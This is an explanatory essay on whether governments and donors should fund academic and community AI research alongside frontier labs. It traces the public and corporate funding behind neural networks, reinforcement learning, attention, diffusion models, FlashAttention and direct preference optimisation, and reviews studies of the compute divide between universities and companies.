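# Funding Academic and Community AI Research Alongside the Frontier Labs

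## The AI research base and the case for funding it

A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and are known as frontier labs. The research base outside these companies is larger but has less money. It consists of universities, public institutes, nonprofits and volunteer groups that do AI research and mostly publish it. Public grants pay for much of the university work. In the United States, many of those grants come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major public funder of university computer science.

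People and ideas often move between the frontier labs and the academic and community research base. Over the past decade, though, the labs have pulled far ahead in money and equipment. Some academics, nonprofits and policy institutes now argue that governments and independent donors should spend more on the research base.

The word "frontier" has no fixed definition. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), a policy paper addressed to the US government, reserves it for the large language models that lead on capability benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. California's 2025 act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead uses a numerical threshold. It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In practice, there are few frontier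 developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five with the most computing power are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta.

### What AI research consumes

The largest cost at the frontier is compute, the processing power that researchers use to train, run and study AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips first designed for graphics that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Researchers budget in GPU-hours, one GPU running for one hour. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. At that price, a doctoral student who keeps four GPUs busy for thirty days uses 2,880 GPU-hours, worth about $4,300 to $8,600.

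*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) breaks down the cost of frontier models such as GPT-4, for which chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars and energy made up only 2 to 6% of the total. The cost of a single training run leaves out most of the spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for trial experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

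Large experiments also need software engineers who can keep hundreds of chips working together. Universities do not have enough of these engineers, as the directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) concede in *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), and hiring is hard at university salaries. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) compares an average of $113,000 for an American computer science professor with $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta. Researchers also need data, and anyone who studies a company's model needs that company's permission, even if that only means having a paid account.

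In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) add another burden, the time it takes to win and administer a grant, which budgets rarely show. The US Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for AI-for-science projects in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks later, and a university without proposal staff and existing partnerships would have struggled to meet it. Allen and Taufer also point out that some computing research still needs little equipment. Theory and software built by small teams are the obvious examples.

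### Using a model, downloading it, rebuilding it

How much outside researchers can learn about a model depends on how much access its developer gives them. The most limited access is ordinary use, in which researchers send text to the company's servers and read the replies. They can measure how often a model gives wrong medical advice, for example, but they can't tell why it does, and the company can change or withdraw the model halfway through a study.

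An open-weight model gives researchers more access because they can download its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. They can then run the model on local machines, look at its internal activity and retrain it for a new purpose, though the developer may still keep the training data and code secret.

The developer of a fully open model also releases the data, code and documentation, and often checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Some questions can't be answered without all of this. For example, nobody can establish from the weights alone whether a model scored well on a test because its training text contained paraphrased copies of the questions. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities could study this problem in Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Seattle nonprofit Ai2, because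 they had its training data and checkpoints. They found that such copies can inflate apparent progress. The example comes from Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), in which the institute describes the merits of its own product, but the study clearly depended on the training data.

Even with everything needed to rebuild a model, researchers still have to pay to train it. Based on the figures in *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*, training the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 took 1,024 GPUs about 56 days. That is nearly 1.4 million GPU-hours, or about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

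Researcher access covers any arrangement that lets outsiders study a company's model. It ranges from a paid account to permission to inspect the model's internal workings and records of how people use it.

### The argument in five premises

Advocates of funding the research base rarely set out their whole case in order. The following is a rough version assembled from their various statements.

1. Publicly funded and openly published research produced much of modern AI.
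2. The resources for AI research have since concentrated in a few firms.
3. Those firms leave some valuable research undone, or do it and keep the results to themselves.
4. Research on the safety of AI systems suffers most from this.
5. Public or independent money can repair enough of the damage to be worth its cost.

The historical premise does much to make the argument persuasive but less to support it logically. Universities did the early work, but this does not show that they must do the next round. Concentration in industry is also not harmful in itself. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 (those that Epoch AI lists as historically or technically important), which an optimist could read as a sign that companies are good at building models.

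The case for funding therefore depends heavily on the claim that some research is neglected. The economic argument for that claim is based on spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people who didn't pay for it. A firm has little reason to fund research whose benefits it can't charge for, and *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that firms underinvest even when they invest heavily. It lists interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), cybersecurity and privacy among the likely gaps. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the neglected work more broadly, as research too speculative, long-term or geographically diffuse to appeal to shareholders.

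Safety research is a higher-stakes case of the same problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier labs neglect the forward-looking research they would need to understand rare catastrophic failures. Safety research also raises a conflict of interest that neglected research in general does not, because a company that studies the dangers of its own product has a stake in the answer. Advocates therefore ask for safety research by people the developers neither employ nor control. A reader who rejects the safety premise can still accept the rest of the argument on grounds of spillover alone.

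The claim that money would help is the one advocates defend least. It is also the only one of the five about what a new grant or computer would do. A government could accept the other four and still waste its money, for instance if public funds replaced private spending that would have happened anyway (crowding out).

### Two statements of the case

In January 2025 OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America*, which called chips, data, energy and talent the keys to winning on AI and cited $175 billion in global funds awaiting investment. A month later the Computing Community Consortium, an NSF-funded body that represents American computing researchers, replied with *Securing America's Future in AI*, in which Gill (2025) wrote up the views of its council members and staff. Gill asks for academic funding in addition to the companies' investment because the two kinds of research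 are complementary. Industry tends towards product-driven improvement, while universities can pursue ideas with a five- to ten-year outlook and train the people whom companies later hire. Gill also asks companies to fund university programmes and release more open models.

As part of the reply, Gill cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model suggested that useful AI innovation may need much less capital than people had thought. If so, a modest grant can achieve more than it used to, but the case for a very large one is weaker. DeepSeek is also a company, so its success is limited evidence of what universities can do.

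OpenAI and the consortium agreed more than their exchange suggests. The blueprint recommends funding the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers compute, data and models. It would also require AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute". This would be in-kind support, meaning computing credits, model access or staff time instead of money. A critic in Maginative's *AI in America*, a trade-press commentary, replied that such gifts would train a workforce on OpenAI's tools at reduced cost. This worry is an example of funder influence, the effect of a funder or likely employer on what researchers study, conclude or publish.

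Klyman and colleagues had made a more ambitious case at Stanford HAI in December 2024. They wrote that no university in the world could build a frontier system to match industry's, and that Google's spending on compute had risen from under $1,000 for its first transformer model (the design behind today's language models) in 2017 to almost $200 million for Gemini Ultra in 2023. They asked for much larger public investment, for "team science" in which universities organise big interdisciplinary groups with shared equipment, and for new government-backed research institutions. They also put worldwide AI industry investment in 2021 at more than 225 times US government grants for academic AI research. Because this compares global investment with one country's grants, it makes the imbalance look larger than a like-for-like comparison would.

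### Match, check or explore

Klyman and colleagues want academia to take a leading role in developing frontier AI, act as a more neutral arbiter in policy debates, and follow ideas with no immediate commercial use. These are different goals, and a funder is unlikely to achieve all three with one budget.

Matching the frontier labs is by far the most expensive option. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in all of fiscal year 2025, by CSIS's count, enough to cover Anthropic's bill for about a month. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a company's compute also serves its customers. But even the $32 billion a year that a national commission recommended in 2021 is less than Anthropic's current annual rate of spending.

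Building a model that trails the frontier costs much less than matching it. Denain and Wu report that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research compute over roughly a year. A follower can copy what has already worked and skip some of the failed experiments, although Denain and Wu consider the evidence for this, which comes from three companies, inconclusive. A government could afford sums of that size, and the capable model it got may be worth having, but it would still trail the best ones.

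Checking the labs is a narrower aim. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) asks whether universities and public-interest researchers keep enough capacity to test companies' claims "without dependence on the firms being evaluated," and disclaims any general entitlement to unlimited computing. Testing those claims requires money for salaries and for compute to run experiments on open models. If final runs take up the same share of research compute at Ai2 as at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, the $2.75 million Olmo 3 run implies a total of between $12 million and $29 million, before salaries. The commitment reported in Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) is larger, at $152 million from NSF and the chipmaker NVIDIA for open models and the infrastructure behind them. Funding alone does not let researchers examine the inside of a closed model if its owner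 refuses. They also need an agreement or a law that gives them access.

Exploring what the labs ignore takes many grants over many years, and most of those grants will lead nowhere. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) argue that US federal money supported alternative approaches to AI long before anyone could tell which would come to dominate. They describe six successors to the present approach that they consider possible but not necessarily likely, including neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the physical structure of nerve tissue, and neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logic. For this kind of exploration, the number of awards matters more than the size of the largest computer. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal year 2025, but its new grants fell by about 20% and the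 share of proposals it funded dropped from 26% to 19%.

### The doubters

The objections come from several directions, and few of them touch all three aims.

- **Scale may matter less than it seems.** Work by Varoquaux and colleagues, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) summarises it, holds that many valuable applications do not need large models, which weakens the case for matching the labs and strengthens the case for research on small systems.
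- **Academics are still publishing.** *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 papers on large general-purpose models from academic institutions against 1,425 from industry, though a count of papers cannot show whether their authors had access to the strongest models.
- **Companies have constraints too.** *Video Understanding* (2026) includes a researcher's recollection that work in industry had its own limits, and that marketing has exaggerated the gap.
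- **Academics may be poor judges of the frontier.** Some participants in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found academics less well informed than lab staff, while more sceptical ones replied that labs answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate.
- **Public money may be redundant.** On this view firms already spend so much that a government would only crowd them out; CSIS answers that public research creates knowledge on which private research builds, which fits the history but does not settle what an extra dollar does today.
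- **Competition may already pay for safety.** *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* itself expects fierce competition to induce considerable safety investment against many kinds of accident, and finds the neglect in the rare catastrophic ones.

Academics themselves have not settled some of these questions. In a 2025 report on the future of the field, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, asked whether academic researchers need much larger compute budgets and whether partnerships with companies would create too large a conflict of interest. The panel also said the problem might be temporary and scale might start to matter less (AAAI, 2025). There is no sign of that yet in Anthropic's compute spending, which Epoch AI finds is growing about fourfold a year.

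## What publicly funded research contributed to modern AI

Klyman and colleagues make one of the strongest versions of the historical claim: "Academic researchers invented nearly all of the core technologies underpinning AI." But universities take money from companies and foundations as well as governments, so academic research isn't always publicly funded. "Invented" is also vague, because one group may have the first idea, another may get it to work on a real problem, and another may make it thousands of times larger. The histories of a few techniques show what each group contributed and who funded the work.

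### Neural networks in the unfashionable years

A neural network is a large set of simple functions arranged in layers. Each function takes a weighted average of its inputs and passes on a result, and training means adjusting the weights until the last layer gives useful answers. In the 1960s nobody knew how to do this efficiently for networks with several layers. Researchers eventually settled on backpropagation, which starts from the error at the last layer and works back one layer at a time. It uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams with popularising the method, although others had found the basic idea earlier.

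Geoffrey Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, and told the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) that he did so "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship". CIFAR and NSERC, Canada's public science and engineering funder, supported him through years when most of the field doubted neural networks (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). In 2004 CIFAR agreed to a research programme that Hinton had proposed with Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others. Yann LeCun, who later shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was an early member. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

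The 2004 programme cost only about $10 million over ten years. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* reports that CIFAR's programmes run for five years at a time and are usually renewed at least once, with federal and provincial governments providing most of the money. Some funders outside government were also patient. Slashdot's *The Believers*, which summarises a magazine profile, describes a call Hinton received in the 1980s from a man at the System Development Corporation who wanted to fund research that either wouldn't work or wouldn't work for a long time.

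The wait lasted until 2012, some 26 years after the backpropagation paper, and it ended with a dataset that came from a different field.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of 14 million photographs with labels in nearly 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li began it at Princeton in 2007, on the theory that a vision system, like a child, needs to see many examples of an object before it can recognise one. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) traces the categories to WordNet, a map of English vocabulary that the psychologist George Miller started in 1985. Li's team first estimated that choosing and labelling the pictures would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, cut this to about two years.

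Accounts of who paid for ImageNet differ. NSF's *Decoding the Visual World* says that one of the agency's awards for early-career faculty supported Fei-Fei Li. Li has said that the project won none of the federal grants she applied for. When the team published the dataset in 2009, it listed Microsoft and Google as her funders. The only NSF grant it mentioned belonged to Kai Li, a Princeton colleague who also had money from four technology companies. The ImageNet team now thanks NSF along with Google, NVIDIA, Amazon's search subsidiary A9, Princeton and Stanford. These accounts may all be true if the NSF award arrived late and paid for the dataset's later growth. Even so, ImageNet is better evidence for academic research in general than for public funding.

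Li's team turned the dataset into an annual contest, and in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, AlexNet. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 85% of the pictures, 10 percentage points better than the previous year's winner. According to Understanding AI, its design differed little from networks LeCun had built in the 1990s. The main change was size, with 60 million adjustable parameters compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998.

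Training a network of that size required hardware that no research funder had paid to develop. In 2006 NVIDIA released CUDA, software that let programmers use its gaming GPUs for other calculations, though investors disliked the expense. Hinton asked NVIDIA for a free card and the company refused, so his group found two gaming cards elsewhere and trained AlexNet on them in under a week. Within months Google had paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students set up. Many more researchers later left universities for industry.

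### Reinforcement learning

A system that learns by reinforcement never sees the right answer. It tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and shifts towards whatever earned more reward. The difficulty is that a reward may come long after the action that earned it. Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis developed a way round this called temporal-difference learning. The system keeps an estimate, V, of how much future reward each situation promises. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and collects reward r, it corrects the estimate for s:

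V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The part in brackets is the difference between the system's previous prediction and its new one. The number α sets how fast the system learns, and γ sets how much it discounts later rewards. A board game program can therefore lower its rating of a bad position as soon as its chances of winning fall, without waiting until it loses.

Andrew Barto, who supervised Sutton, recounts the funding history in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM. In 1977 the US Air Force's basic research office began paying a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to examine a theory by A. H. Klopf, an Air Force scientist. Klopf believed that living things try to maximise something like pleasure, whereas mainstream physiology held that they try to stay in balance. The Air Force asked only for annual reports and a final report.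 Barto, then a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton spent nearly all their time on the question, with no pressure to publish. They rejected parts of Klopf's theory but kept the idea of a learner that maximises reward.

NSF supported the work later, and its own histories date that support slightly too early. NSF's *Reinforcement Learning* cites a well-known experiment, in which a computer learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, as an example of 1980s research with NSF support. But Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published that experiment in 1983, and NSF dates Barto's first award to 1984. The Air Force probably paid for most of the experiment.

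One of the method's best-known successes came in 2016, 39 years after the first Air Force grant, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* also cites chatbots such as ChatGPT, which companies refine with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Public funders did not support this research consistently over those decades. Barto said in Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) that he could get no money for periods because his topic was out of fashion.

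The idea of reinforcement learning predates Barto's work in Massachusetts. He acknowledges a debt to Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program at IBM learned by playing against itself, and to Alan Turing's 1948 proposal for a machine with "pleasure" and "pain" signals. The Air Force and NSF funded a revival of the idea and the mathematics that made it usable.

### Attention

Attention has the clearest public pedigree of the group. In early 2014, neural translation systems squeezed a whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, then wrote the translation from that list. Long sentences suffered. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed the bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Their system keeps a separate representation, h, of every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, it scores all the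 source words for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. For the i-th word of the translation, this average is:

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Here α_ij is the weight on source word j when the system produces output word i. In one English-to-French example, the older kind of system began to lose the meaning after about 30 words, while the new one translated the whole sentence correctly. Overall, the new system performed about as well as the established statistical systems, even though neural translation was only a year or so old.

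"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" acknowledges funding and computing support from NSERC, CIFAR, the Canada Research Chairs programme and two public computing services. A German company, Planet Intelligent Systems, also supported Dzmitry Bahdanau, the first author. The best model trained for 252 hours on a single GPU. Alex Graves had used a similar attention mechanism for handwriting in 2013, but his could only move forwards along the text, a serious limitation in translation because word order changes between languages.

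### Diffusion image models

To train a diffusion model, researchers take real images and add random noise in many small steps until only static remains. A neural network learns to undo the steps. To make a new image, the network starts from static and repeatedly removes noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists video, protein design and weather forecasting among other uses of diffusion models.

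Diffusion models took about seven years to go from first paper to mass use, and a different mix of funders paid at each stage. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015) introduced the approach and was funded by the US Office of Naval Research, the education nonprofit Khan Academy and three private foundations. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), from the University of California, Berkeley, made it produce convincing pictures. A Navy award and an NSF student fellowship supported that work, and Google lent the chips.

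Diffusion was still slow, because the network had to process every pixel at every step. A mainly German university team solved this in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) by compressing the image first and running the diffusion on the compressed version. Germany's national research foundation and its economics ministry helped fund the work, the ministry through a project on safe AI for automated driving. The start-up Stability AI then paid for the compute to train a large version, Stable Diffusion, which it released to the public in 2022.

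### What companies produced

The earliest problem for the premise is that a telephone company, AT&T, paid for a working, profitable neural network well before AlexNet. LeCun joined its research arm, Bell Labs, in 1988 after a year as a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton. There he developed convolutional networks, which pass the same small pattern detectors over every part of an image. Banks were using them to read cheques by the mid-1990s, and at one point, according to a book that Understanding AI quotes, LeCun's system read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.

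The transformer, which underlies today's language models, is even harder to credit to public funding. Eight researchers published it in 2017, and all of them did the work at Google, though one was a University of Toronto student on an internship. They kept the attention mechanism and dropped the recurrent network around it, which had to process a sentence one word at a time. In a transformer, the words of a passage attend to each other directly, so a GPU can process the whole passage at once during training.

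Google did not need a large budget to develop the transformer. The larger of the two translation models in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours, which a university department could have afforded. Google built on the Montreal work, but the transformer was still an original and extremely important idea, and it came from a company for reasons other than money for chips.

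Money, by contrast, mattered a great deal for large-scale language models. Bengio and colleagues had proposed a neural language model, which predicts words with a neural network, in 2003. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and its training took roughly 14,000 times as many arithmetic operations as that of the 2017 translation model. It could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Few people had expected this from scale alone, so OpenAI contributed an experimental discovery as well as money, and no university could have afforded the experiment.

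Sorted by stage, the cases look like this:

| Technique | First idea | Working demonstration | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks for images | Mostly universities and public institutes | Bell Labs (1990s), Toronto (2012) | Companies |
| Reinforcement learning | Turing (1948), IBM (1950s), revived in Massachusetts (from 1977) | Massachusetts (1983) | Google DeepMind (2016) |
| Attention | Toronto (2013), Montreal (2014) | Montreal (2014) | Google (from 2017) |
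| Transformer | Google (2017) | Google (2017) | OpenAI, Google |
| Diffusion models | Stanford and Berkeley (2015) | Berkeley (2020), Munich and Heidelberg (2021) | Companies (from 2022) |

The premise holds up well for first ideas, with the transformer as a large exception. It has mixed support for demonstrations and weak support for scaling. A much broader study, *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in 25 years of AI papers. Purely academic teams published most of the work and were several times more likely to write unconventional papers, though such papers are not necessarily good. Purely industrial teams were several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models, and their papers were more likely to become highly cited. Both patterns held after adjusting for subfield, team size, seniority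 and prestige.

AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on both corporate research and publicly funded data. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats the 2024 Nobel Prize for it as recognition of work that a corporate lab conceived, carried out and funded. In the University of Chicago's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority*, two of the university's professors argue that AlphaFold could not function without the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scientists filled over decades with public money. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second supports public funding of biology and shared data at least as much as public funding of AI.

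### Would companies have found these methods anyway?

A sceptic can accept this history and still doubt that the grants made much difference, because someone else might have made the same discoveries a little later. Rediscovery was common. Backpropagation had several inventors, and Graves came close to the Montreal form of attention a year earlier. In September 2014, the Montreal team and a team at Google each posted a paper on a neural translation system. Google was already working on the problem that attention solved, and somebody there would probably have solved it within a few years.

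Neural networks for images are a harder case for the sceptic. AT&T had the technology, a commercial use for it and LeCun, but progress still stalled. Understanding AI attributes this to a lack of fast enough chips and large enough datasets. If that is right, no grant could have produced AlexNet in 1998, and once gaming chips and millions of labelled photographs existed, somebody was likely to try building such a network.

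But anyone who tried had to know how to train such a network, and few people did. Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, recalled to Toronto Life that Hinton's lab in the early 2000s had ten or so students, at a time when research money was scarce and job offers from industry even more so. Without public money, many of these students would presumably have worked on something else, and the field would have had to train their replacements after 2012.

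The grants most likely led to the methods arriving earlier than they otherwise would have. No one knows how many years earlier, and the gap probably differs a lot between techniques. It may be very small for attention and larger for neural networks and reinforcement learning, which companies mostly ignored for long periods.

### The programmes that failed

These stories are also a biased sample, because people tell the ones that ended well. The University of Chicago article, which argues against cuts to federal research budgets, credits federal money with generative AI, AlphaFold, self-driving cars and modern computing hardware. It mentions no failures, yet one of its sources is a history of Strategic Computing, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 1983 to 1993 for about $1 billion. DARPA wanted machine intelligence, including an autonomous vehicle and an assistant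 for fighter pilots. It got useful advances in parallel computing but came nowhere near that goal. Over roughly the same years, Japan's government spent several hundred million dollars on its Fifth Generation project to build computers specialised for logical reasoning, an approach that hardly any current AI system uses.

A fair accounting would include the cost of failed and ordinary projects as well as successes. NSF puts its support for research on how computers interpret images at more than $1 billion since the late 1960s, which is closer to the real cost of its contribution to image recognition than one career award. Likewise, the 2004 neural networks programme that Research Money calls CIFAR's "most notable success" was part of a larger portfolio.

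The portfolio may still have been good value, since one success on the scale of neural networks could make up for many failures. Case histories can't establish whether it was, but they suggest that funders had little idea in advance which projects would succeed and that reviewers rejected some of the best ones.

### Academic methods that the labs have adopted since 2020

Most of this history comes from a time when a good university lab had roughly the same equipment as a company. Universities now have far less than companies do, so it is more useful for a funder to know whether they still produce methods that the frontier labs want. Two examples from Stanford suggest that they do.

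*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) describes an attention method that needs a weight for every pairing of a source word with an output word. This was not a problem for sentences of 15 to 40 words, but the paper includes a warning that it might limit other uses. By 2022 it was a serious constraint. A passage of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) requires a table of 100 million scores, and a large model computes many such tables.

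Tri Dao, then a doctoral student, and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo saw that GPUs were spending much of their time moving these tables in and out of memory. A GPU has a large, slow memory and a small, very fast one. The team's algorithm, FlashAttention, cuts the calculation into blocks that fit in the fast memory and keeps running totals, so the GPU never has to store the full table. The result is the same as before, apart from rounding. The arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length, but the extra memory grows only in proportion to the length. In the team's tests, GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, trained up to three times faster than with a standard implementation. NSF, the US National Institutes of Health and several companies helped fund the work. PyTorch, the programming library that Meta created and most AI researchers use, included the method within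 a year.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023, simplifies how developers train a chatbot on human preferences. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. This method works, but it is unstable and involves several models at once.

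Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward model is unnecessary. For any given reward, mathematics determines the best chatbot under that penalty, and the formula also runs backwards, so the chatbot's own probabilities imply a reward. The developer can therefore train on the comparisons directly, by minimising

−log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

where w is the answer that people preferred and l the one they rejected, π is the probability that the chatbot now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original gave. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training discourages drift. In plain terms, each comparison makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is largest where the chatbot currently ranks the two wrongly.

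The method spread quickly. The Stanford group had tested it on models of up to about 6 billion parameters, and in 2024 Meta used it to train its Llama 3 models, the largest of which had 405 billion. OpenAI added it to the service that lets customers adapt its models. It has not replaced reinforcement learning, which developers still use heavily to train models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

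## How computing power and researchers moved to companies

The largest model that Meta trained with direct preference optimisation was almost seventy times the size of the largest one the Stanford group had tested. Researchers call this kind of gap the compute divide. They have tried to measure it by counting who builds the biggest models and by asking academics what hardware they have, and the results depend a good deal on the method.

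### Who builds the largest models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) uses a database of about 650 notable models and the amount of arithmetic, or compute, used to train each one. It classes a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter among models of about the same date. Academic labs built about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up entirely of company researchers built about 81% in 2022.

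Because the definition is relative, academics could drop out of the top quarter without losing any equipment. Training compute for notable models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, whereas Moore's law, the long-run trend in chips, implies a doubling every two years. If chips had followed Moore's law at a constant price, the cost of a leading training run would have risen about 2.8-fold a year, or roughly 180-fold in five years. A university lab with a steady budget would have fallen behind quickly even as its computers improved.

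The choice of models probably doesn't explain the fall. Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that were notable only because they were widely used or deployed, since companies find customers more easily than universities do. They also found a wide gap on simpler measures. Companies alone released 16 of the 23 models from 2022 with more than a billion parameters, and academic institutions alone released one. Among models that learn from unlabelled data, the largest from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. The team trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government facility, but used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest company model.

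Some of the fall may reflect what academics prefer to study. A small improvement in a heavily explored area can make a company money but offers an academic little that is new. Besiroglu and colleagues also compared 25 machine learning topics, covering about 1.2 million publications. From 2012 to 2021, academic-only teams' share of publications tended to fall most in topics where abstracts increasingly used words such as "GPU" and "large-scale". High costs could have caused this by pushing academics out, but so could companies moving quickly into the topics they found most profitable.

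Many academics adapted by studying models that companies had released. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the number of papers on Google's language model BERT more than tripled to 65 between 2019 and 2021.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reached similar conclusions in a 2023 article for the journal Science. According to Eastwood's summary from MIT's business school, *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, company models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, and the largest model of the year came from a company 96% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues measured size by the number of parameters, which is a rougher guide than training compute because developers can train a small model for longer. Thompson also co-wrote the Besiroglu study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

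Thompson contrasts AI with drug research, where academia and companies do roughly equal amounts of the work. Universities can afford to look for new drug targets and leave the expensive clinical trials to companies. AI research is harder to divide this way because anyone who wants to add a new ability to ChatGPT has to build on the entire existing model, which OpenAI owns.

### What the counts leave out

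The academic share has since fallen further, at least by one count. Allen and Taufer report that Epoch AI found no notable models from academia in 2024. About a tenth of that year's notable models did not come from companies, and these were presumably made by collaborations or by organizations such as nonprofits and public institutes.

Epoch AI's database includes any model that meets at least one of several criteria: at least 1,000 citations, historical importance, a state-of-the-art result, wide use or a notable deployment. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped the last two criteria because they clearly favour companies.

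The bigger limitation is that the count includes only models. FlashAttention and direct preference optimisation are methods, so neither would put Stanford on the list, however many companies adopted them. Datasets, theory, safety tests and explanations of how a model works don't count either. A score of zero is therefore good evidence that universities have stopped building leading systems, but weak evidence about whether they still contribute to them.

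### What hardware academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics, most of them doctoral students, from 35 institutions about their access to GPUs. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% of respondents had access to the H100, then NVIDIA's newest data-centre chip. The researchers recruited this small sample in April 2024 through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups, so the results are a rough guide to the field and may over-represent people who wanted to complain.

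The survey's most quoted figure is that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, meaning rented machines. That figure overstates the problem, because universities usually save money by owning their hardware. A machine with eight A100 chips, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But owned machines don't provide extra capacity when a project needs it, and people have to queue for them. One respondent reported waiting two or three days for GPUs, and another said that waits got much longer before conference deadlines. Respondents also reported that 41% of their institutions' clusters could not run a job across several machines.

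Two-thirds of respondents rated their computing at 3 out of 5 or lower, and most said they would run more expensive experiments if they could. This counts against the idea that academics simply prefer cheaper topics.

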